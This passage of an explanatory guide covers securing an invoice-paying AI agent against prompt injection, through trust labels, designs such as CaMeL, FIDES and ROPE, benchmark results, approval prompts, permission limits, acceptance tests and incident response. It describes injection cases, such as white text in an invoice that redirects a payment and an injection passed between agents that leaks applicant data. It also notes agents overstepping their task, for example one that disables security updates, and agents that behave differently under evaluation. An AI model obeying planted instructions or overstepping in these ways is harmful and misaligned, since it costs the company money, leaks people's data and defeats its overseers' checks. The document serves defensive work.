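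The check also has to cover data that a call will read. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one call. The agent hasn't read anything secret before that call, so a check on only the data it already has would allow the email. Their system works out what label the data will have after the tool reads the ledger, and blocks the call before it starts.

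Once the planner reads one untrusted email, all its later decisions are labelled untrusted too, so it can't pay any more bills. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a name, such as `#invoice_1.total`, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. When the planner needs to know something about the text, it can have the reader answer yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer but can't put an instruction in it.

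### A bank account number from an email

For the invoice agent, the most useful rule covers the "pay to" field, which must match the account in the company's supplier records:

| Proposed "pay to" value | Where it came from | Trust label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ending 0417 | Supplier records | Trusted | Allowed |
| Account ending 8852 | White text in the invoice | Untrusted | Refused, because it isn't in the records |
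| Account ending 0417 | Printed on the invoice | Untrusted | Allowed once software finds the same number in that supplier's record |

Under strict labels, the account number on the invoice would stay untrusted even though it is correct, and the agent would have to look it up in the records. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares values instead. A sensitive value passes if it appears in a source that the task's rule accepts: the user's own request, an authenticated source the user named, or the user's protected records. A model picks the rule for each field before the agent reads any outside text, and ordinary software enforces it. The software compares account numbers, so rewording the white text doesn't help the thief.

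The company should accept a value for this field only from the supplier records, since even an authenticated email may come from a mailbox that a thief has broken into. The records must also be correct. *Agenra* (2026) points out that if someone tampers with a directory, software can follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. But the rules also sharply reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 98.8% to 52.5% for banking tasks and from 93.3% to 47.6% for chat tasks.

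The same rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but it completed only 37.5% of banking tasks and 20.0% of chat tasks. With the rules switched off, FIDES let 21 injections through. In this test, the rules stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text let the agent complete more tasks with the rules on.

The zero result may not hold outside the benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it could mistakenly mark one of them as trusted.

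Newer designs reduce task completion less. In tests by Li, Cao and Xiao with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while task completion fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed 43.1% of tasks. In the subset of runs they timed, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

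ToolFence did much worse against long attacks, in which the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, the lowest among the defences tested with Qwen3-max. ToolFence lets a separate model grant permissions that the original plan left out, which makes it more flexible, but that model could approve something harmful.

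### Filters, training and attackers who adapt

Two easier defences don't change the agent's design. One is a filter that scans incoming text and removes anything that looks like an injection. The other is training the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Both can make attacks succeed less often, but neither guarantees that the agent won't take a particular action.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapts. Over six rounds, a language model writes an injection, sees how often it succeeded, and tries to improve it, without being told which defence it faces. On the older model GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded.

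| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent (rules for each task) | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
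| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

CaMeL resisted attacks best on the weaker model. On GPT-5.4-mini, Progent, CaMeL and ROPE were about equally secure, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the other two. The teams that built ROPE and AutoDojo share several members, so an independent test of ROPE would be stronger evidence.

The banking tasks are the most relevant to the invoice agent. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the model, 13.2% of adapted attacks in those tasks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded against CaMeL or ROPE. The undefended agent completed 93.8% of the tasks, compared with 81.2% for ROPE and 37.5% for CaMeL.

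Filters are much less reliable when the user's request is vague. When the request left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", adapted attacks got past the PIGuard filter 54.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. An injection that reads like another item on the list is hard for a filter to detect. "Go through the morning's mail" is vague in the same way.

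*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that defences outside the model worked much better than those inside it. In more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test didn't cover tool calls, and code can recognise a known secret more easily than a bad payment.

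However, training has improved enough that an added defence may not be worth using for every agent. Without one, only 1.8% of the adapted attacks in AutoDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding CaMeL cut this to 0.5% but reduced task completion from 70.2% to 40.4%. Few companies would accept that reduction for an agent that drafts meeting notes. An agent that can send money needs more protection because an attacker can keep trying, but adding a rule on the "pay to" field takes much less work than rebuilding the whole agent around CaMeL.

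### When the plan depends on the text

CaMeL works least well on tasks that can't be planned in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this. In some, a website emails a login code and asks the user to enter it, so the agent has to follow an outside instruction to finish the task.

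CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but that has little value when the agent completes no tasks. PIGuard completed about 10% with GPT-4o because it removed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded.

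ROPE suits such work better because it checks only the sensitive values and doesn't fix the order of the agent's actions. Ma, Xiao and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it, and that 0.3% of attacks succeeded with ROPE. The attack success rate against ROPE on these tasks was higher in the AutoDojo tests, at 2.9% after adaptation.

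Kravchenko and colleagues instead let the agent start a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted document. The copy may return only an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "advertisement", and the original agent continues without having read the document. A hijacked copy can still pick a false answer from the list. If it labels a complaint as an advertisement, nobody loses money, but a customer may never get a reply.

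### What the rules miss

Someone has to write the labels and rules before software can enforce them. According to Michael and Roesner, CaMeL and FIDES build one security policy into the product for every user. A single policy works for the "pay to" rule, which should be the same for the clerk and the manager, but not for rules about sharing information, because users want to share it with different recipients.

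These designs also trust the user. If the manager asks the agent to pay an accomplice who is in the supplier records, the labels allow the payment. The designs also trust the clerk's request to settle the morning's bills, so the payment service still has to check the clerk's permissions.

False information can also pass, as when an injection makes the reader produce an empty summary. Costa and colleagues also note that someone who can observe the agent's actions may learn something from them. If the agent emails the auditor only when a supplier is in dispute, sending the email reveals the dispute, whatever the email contains.

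The labels can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the applicant database did not affect the agent that read the database or the coordinating agent. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the injection, into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the instructions as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

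The repair sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving planner never reads the data. In the paper's wider tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the repair. Likewise, when the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a supplier's website, it should send the address as data rather than as part of the instruction.

### Fewer requests for approval

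Labels can also reduce the number of approval prompts. Many agents require approval for every consequential action because their software can't detect which ones untrusted text has influenced. With labels, the software can allow actions that satisfy the rules and require a person's approval for the rest.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured the difference on AgentDojo. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. These are their results with the model o3-mini:

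| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action it leads to. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine prompts but makes the one decision far more important. If the manager vouched for the invoice without noticing the white text, the agent would treat the thief's instruction as trusted. The company shouldn't let users vouch for mail from outsiders, or should at least show the manager all the text that the model will receive.

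Some approval prompts have to stay because, as Kolluri and colleagues caution, labels can replace approval as a defence against attackers but not as a check on the model's own mistakes. For example, a reply to a supplier could promise a payment date the company can't meet, even if it contains only information the supplier is allowed to read. For these prompts, they suggest showing where the data came from. A manager who sees "This account number came from an email and isn't in the supplier records" has a better reason to stop than one who sees only the account number.

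## Choosing an arrangement and testing it

Few companies need every control covered so far. Four questions, asked in this order, show which ones a particular agent needs:

1. Is a user present while the agent works? If so, the agent should carry a token that names both the user and the agent, so that services can apply the user's permissions. If not, it needs its own identity, and nobody will be there to answer an approval prompt.
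2. Do the people who use it differ in what they may do? If so, services have to check the user's permissions on every request, because a fixed ceiling alone gives the most junior user everything the agent has. If everyone has the same access, the ceiling may be enough, and the user's name matters mainly for the log.
3. Does it read text that outsiders can write? If so, the company should assume that an outsider can attempt any action the agent can take. The agent then needs a low ceiling, limits for each task, and trusted records for values such as account numbers.
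4. Can someone undo the worst thing it could do, and would anyone notice in time? If not, the company should remove that action or hold it for approval.

The order of the questions matters because the worst thing an agent could do depends on whose permissions it has. A company that starts with the fourth question may add approval prompts for actions it could have removed from the agent's permissions.

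AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* makes the same distinction as the first question. An agent either works explicitly for a user, within that user's permissions, or works autonomously when a schedule, event, alarm or another agent triggers it. The invoice agent does both, so the company should answer the questions separately for the daytime sessions and the nightly job. If a person started the chain, the token should still name that person, even when another agent triggers the work.

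### Three other agents

The same questions lead to different arrangements for a personal mail assistant, a support agent that staff in several roles share, and a maintenance agent that runs unattended.

| | Mail assistant | Support agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User present? | Usually | Yes | No |
| Users differ in access? | No, it has one user | Yes | No users |
| Reads outsiders' text? | Yes, incoming mail | Yes, customers' messages | Yes, in server logs |
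| Worst step nobody can undo | Sending private mail to a stranger | Leaking customers' records | Deleting live data and its backups |
| Whose permissions | The user's, narrowed by scopes | The overlap of the employee's, the agent's and the task's | Its own, with a low ceiling |
| Approval | Before sending to a new address | Before large refunds | Before any extra permission |

The mail assistant can use its owner's permissions because it serves nobody else, but it doesn't need the owner's password or the right to delete mail permanently. A token for reading, archiving and drafting covers most of the work. Before the assistant writes to a new address, the owner should see the whole message and the recipient, then approve it. While the owner is asleep, the assistant can sort mail and write drafts but shouldn't send anything.

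Suppose trainees who use the support agent may see customers' contact details, while supervisors may also see payment histories and refund up to $500. The services check the employee's permissions. The agent's own permissions prevent it from exporting the customer list for anyone, and a task limit restricts it to the customer whose ticket is open. If a customer chats with the agent directly, that customer is the user, so the agent should be able to read only that customer's account.

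These checks have to run on every call. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies describe a support agent that received broad access at start-up and kept relying on the access decisions made then. An attacker who compromised its scheduling component could use account-management functions, then move on to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

A stranger can leave instructions in a log that the maintenance agent reads, because web servers often log what visitors type. The agent can also do damage without an attacker. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarting the system. The company should let the maintenance agent restart services and install approved patches, but not change update settings, delete data or reach the backups. If a repair needs more permissions, the agent can file a request and wait. An engineer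 can then grant the extra permission for that repair only, as Microsoft recommends, while the agent's identity stays the same.

### What a hijack would cost

A rough calculation, using invented figures for the company, can show how much each arrangement is worth. The invoice agent runs 10,000 times a month, 1 run in 1,000 meets an attack, and 5% of attacks work. That makes one hijack every two months. Each hijacked agent makes one payment, as large as its permissions allow. Half the hijacks happen in the clerk's sessions and half in the manager's.

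```
expected monthly loss = runs × share attacked × share that succeed
                        × average payment × share that reviewers miss
```

Without approval prompts, the last term is 1. With them, it is the share of harmful requests that people approved in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which was 55% with the plainest prompts and 24.2% with the best.

| | User's permissions | Agent's fixed ceiling | Both |
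|---|---|---|---|
| One hijack in the clerk's session | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| One hijack in the manager's session | $50,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected monthly loss, no approval | $12,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Expected monthly loss, reviewers miss 55% | $6,875 | $550 | $275 |
| Expected monthly loss, reviewers miss 24.2% | $3,025 | $242 | $121 |

An agent with a fixed ceiling and no reviewer loses less than one with the manager's permissions and the best prompts. Approval alone would reduce the loss to $1,000 only if reviewers missed no more than 8% of bad payments. No group in the experiments by Yan or by Hossain and colleagues came close to that rate. At the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, the expected loss with the user's permissions would be $10,800.

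An average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. With the user's permissions, the company would lose nothing in most months and $50,000 about once every four months. A small company should check whether it could survive a single $50,000 loss as well as whether it can afford $12,500 a month.

Nobody knows the real attack rate, but it doesn't affect the ranking, because if twice as many attacks succeed, every expected loss in the table doubles. The number of payments per hijack matters more. Without a limit on the daily total, 30 payments could cost up to 30 times as much as one.

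### When the fixed ceiling is the worst choice

The ranking depends on who uses the agent. If the manager started only 3% of the runs, the expected loss would fall to $750 with the user's permissions but stay at $1,000 with the fixed ceiling. The two are equal at 4%. An agent that mostly serves people with little access is therefore safer with their permissions than with a ceiling that exceeds them.

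The difference can be much larger when the attacker wants data. Suppose a hijacked support agent leaks every customer record it can read, and each leaked record costs the company $10. A trainee may read 50 records and a supervisor 500, but the agent's own identity can read all 20,000 because it has to help everyone. With the same 0.5 hijacks a month, split evenly between trainees and supervisors, the losses would be:

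| Arrangement | Records leaked per hijack, on average | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| User's permissions | 275 | $1,375 |
| Agent's fixed ceiling | 20,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | 275 | $1,375 |
| Both, plus a limit to the open ticket | 1 | $5 |

Here the agent's ceiling is higher than any user's permissions, so it adds no restriction beyond them. Nearly all the restriction comes from limiting the agent to one ticket.

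The $100,000 also leaves out any records that trainees could get from the agent just by asking, with no attacker involved.

### Counting the reviewer's time

Suppose the invoice agent sends 200 approval requests a day and the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour (both figures are invented). In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time per request was 16.3 seconds with the plainest prompt and 33.2 seconds with the prompt that had the lowest miss rate. At those speeds, the reviewer would spend about 0.9 hours a day on requests with the plainest prompt and 1.8 hours with the other. Over a month of 22 working days, the slower prompt would add about 21 hours of review, which would cost about $830.

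The better prompt cuts the expected loss by $3,850 a month when the agent has the user's permissions, far more than it costs, but by only $154 when both limits are in place. With both limits, even having a person review all 200 requests is hard to justify by the money saved, because the better prompts would prevent $379 of expected losses and take about $1,620 of the reviewer's time.

The better prompt would also delay more real bills. If nearly all 200 requests are genuine, the refusal rates in the experiment would delay about 28 bills a day, compared with 17 for the plainest prompt. However, a finance office receives far fewer harmful requests than the experiment included, and an agent there may refuse less often.

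So the company should set the limits first and require approval for cases the limits can't resolve. If only 20 of the 200 payments lack a matching purchase order, reviewing those with the better prompt takes 11 minutes a day. These calculations count only stolen payments, so they don't justify dropping approval for contracts, messages or other actions whose harm is hard to price.

### What governments and providers recommend

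The strictest advice is in the Five Eyes guidance, issued by six agencies, including CISA and the NSA from the United States. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process.

NIST is still working on its guide. It took comments on its concept paper about agent identity until 2 April (NIST, 2026). Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of those comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, NIST's views on how to set up agents come mainly from its August post.

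| | Whose permissions | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | Each agent has its own identity and minimal access, and a central service checks every request | Before high-impact actions, which the operator defines and not the agent |
| NIST | The agent has its own identity, with permissions tied to the user or system that operates it | Sparingly, because frequent requests cause consent fatigue |
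| AWS | The user's permissions limit work done for a user, and the agent's own identity covers the rest | According to the risk of the action |
| Microsoft | Each agent has its own identity, a named owner and small roles for particular tasks | Before high-impact actions such as deleting, exporting or changing permissions |

All four say each agent should have its own identity, and all oppose shared credentials. AWS explains most clearly how to combine the agent's authority with the user's. The token carries the user's name as a signed statement, and the agent never takes over the user's login. Microsoft says teams often can't explain whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two, and advises them to write down the answer before deployment.

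The sources differ most on which tasks an agent should do at all. An agent that pays bills probably fails the six agencies' low-risk test. To follow their advice, the company could have the agent match invoices and prepare payments, and have a person submit them. An ordinary program could also pay the bills that match a purchase order exactly, leaving only the unclear ones to the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, by contrast, allows an agent to carry out financial transactions, make deletions and send outside messages after stricter approval.

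AWS and Microsoft sell agent platforms, which gives them a reason to favour wider use. The agencies don't pay for work that stays manual. The agencies recommend increasing access in phases, so a company could reasonably start with what they advise and extend the agent's permissions as it passes tests.

Guidance also differs on how often to ask a person. AWS's baseline lets agents read without approval but requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes. For a busy agent, this could produce the stream of requests that NIST warns about and that AWS itself says leads to rubber-stamping. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a middle tier, called "notify", between acting freely and waiting for approval. That tier suits changes that are easy to reverse, such as putting an invoice in a folder. NIST also points to "flight plans", which let a person approve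 a planned set of actions at once.

The agencies suggest that several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve when the stakes are high. AWS warns against relying on a model to rate the risk of a request if it has read the same untrusted content, because an attacker's text could persuade it that the request is harmless. AWS recommends using fixed code for that decision instead. The agencies' suggestion is compatible with this advice only if the other agents don't read the invoice, because the white text might fool all of them.

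### Acceptance tests

Before the invoice agent handles real money, the company should test it on a copy of the payment system with test accounts. OpenAI advises checking that each control works where the effect would occur. For a payment, that means checking the payment service, because an agent's reply that it refused a request doesn't prove that no money moved.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
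|---|---|---|
| A junior user asks for too much | Logs in as the clerk and tells the agent to pay a $1,900 bill, then to split it into smaller payments | The payment service refuses every payment, and the clerk can still read invoices |
| A planted instruction | Hides text in an invoice that directs the payment to a test account | No money or data reaches the test account, even if the model tries to send it |
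| Access revoked during a task | Removes the manager's payment rights after the agent has opened an invoice but before it pays | The next payment request fails, as do requests from any agent helping with the task |
| An action changed after approval | Approves $1,900 to the account ending 0417, then changes the account or the amount before the payment runs | The service refuses the changed payment and requires a new approval |
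| An approval used twice | Sends the approved payment again | The supplier receives one payment |
| No answer | Lets an approval request expire | The payment doesn't run, and the agent reports the unpaid bill |
| A log that names both | Picks a payment at random and gives the log to someone outside the finance team | That person can name the user, the agent, the approver and the result |
| Ordinary work | Runs 100 genuine bills that satisfy the rules | The agent pays them correctly without extra prompts |

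The last test is there because an agent that refuses everything would pass most of the others.

The tester should give the agent the invoice containing the planted instruction and see what the model does. The tester should also send the thief's payment request straight to the gateway with the agent's credentials, as if the attack had already fooled the model. The gateway should refuse this request every time, because fixed code makes that decision.

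Testing only through the model can give false confidence. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row, if the attempts are independent. The six agencies also warn that agents can respond differently to identical prompts and may behave differently during evaluation. A good result from the model is therefore not a reason for the company to raise the ceiling.

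The changed-action test checks whether an approval applies only to the exact payment the person reviewed. Hossain and colleagues designed their approval system to tie each decision to the tool, file and recipient that the person reviewed, and to check again if any of these change. A tester should also try changes that look harmless, such as a different currency or a second recipient.

The company has to choose a time limit for the revocation test in advance. Suppose a hijacked agent pays a thief $2,000 every minute with a token that lasts an hour. If the payment service checks only the token, the thief could collect $120,000 after the company has withdrawn the manager's rights. A daily limit of $10,000 would cap the loss at that amount, and checking the manager's rights before each payment would stop the payments as soon as those rights were withdrawn.

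Testers who want a longer list can draw on OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a community catalogue of testable security requirements. The company should also add its own cases, such as asking the maintenance agent to delete an audit log. The six agencies want the system to hold any such request until a person has reviewed it.

A passed test applies only to the version tested. AWS advises repeating automated tests after a model update and watching for gradual changes in behaviour. New tools call for the same checks. OpenAI notes that an update can allow a read-only connection to make changes, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

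### What to log

Microsoft and OpenAI both list the details that investigators need. Put together for one payment, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:31:08Z",
  "user": "manager@company.example",
  "agent": "invoice-agent@company.example",
  "task": "morning-mail-1204",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "action": "pay 1900.00 USD to account ending 0417",
  "approved_by": "manager@company.example",
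  "decision": "allowed",
  "result": "paid, reference 88317"
}
```

An investigator can use the "task" field to connect this entry with those from the mail service, the gateway and any other agent that worked on the same job. "Decision" and "result" need separate fields because an attempt the gateway blocked needs a different response from a payment that went through. For the nightly run, the "user" field should record that no user was present.

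Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's replies may look complete but is useless to an investigator, because it leaves out the tool calls and the decisions about them. Saving everything the agent reads could make the log another place for data to leak from, so OpenAI recommends keeping references and decisions while removing or protecting private content.

The agent must not be able to change these records. The six agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, so the gateway and the payment service should write the entries.

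### Warning signs

An arrangement that passes its tests can still get worse in use. One early sign is that administrators widen the agent's permissions whenever it gets an "access denied" error. AWS advises them to check first whether the agent should have been trying that action. The error can mean that the agent's permissions are too narrow or that an attacker is steering it.

Other signs are easy to look for:

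- Several agents use one key, or an agent logs in with a person's role.
- Somebody gave a pilot project administrator rights to get it working, and it still has them.
- Temporary permissions have no expiry date.
- The company reviews agents' access once a year, as it does for employees, although it connects new tools every month.
- Reviewers approve nearly everything, and faster than they used to.
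- The agent asks users for passwords. NIST warns that features for requesting extra information from a user can also collect credentials.

Because a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, the company should also look at how long reviewers spend on unusual requests.

A 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity security products and so benefits from alarming results, suggests that many organisations would find problems if they looked. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 99.7% of the IT and security leaders surveyed said their organisation had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents could access. But only about 51% of organisations checked access against policy in real time, and 42% of the leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36% of the IT respondents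 said they could always trace access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it.

Among employees, 76% said they had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. If that is even roughly right, a company can't assume that its list of approved agents is complete. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running and denying access to any that aren't in it. OpenAI adds that controls which make ordinary work difficult can push people towards tools the company doesn't oversee. Many complaints about the agent's limits are therefore also worth investigating.

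### Cutting off an agent

When something goes wrong, the company has to both stop the agent's work and withdraw its authority. Some organisations in the survey could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session. For the invoice agent, the steps could be:

1. Stop the running task and every agent it started.
2. Disable the agent's identity so that the authorization server issues no new tokens.
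3. Cancel existing tokens and sessions, then send a test request to each service to confirm that it refuses them.
4. Search the log for completed payments and messages. Call the bank about any payment it may still be able to recall.
5. Fix the cause and repeat the acceptance tests before turning the agent back on.

OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that will contain a problem. If someone has tampered with the payment tool, staff could disable it and let the agent keep reading invoices. If an attacker has the agent's key, staff should disable the agent's whole identity, because they can't tell which requests are genuine.

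Someone has to know how to respond to an incident before it happens. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling the agent, replacing its credentials and reversing common mistakes. OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It also recommends keeping a written record for each agent of who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what has to happen before the agent can resume. The company should hold at least one drill overnight, when the nightly job is running and the manager is asleep.
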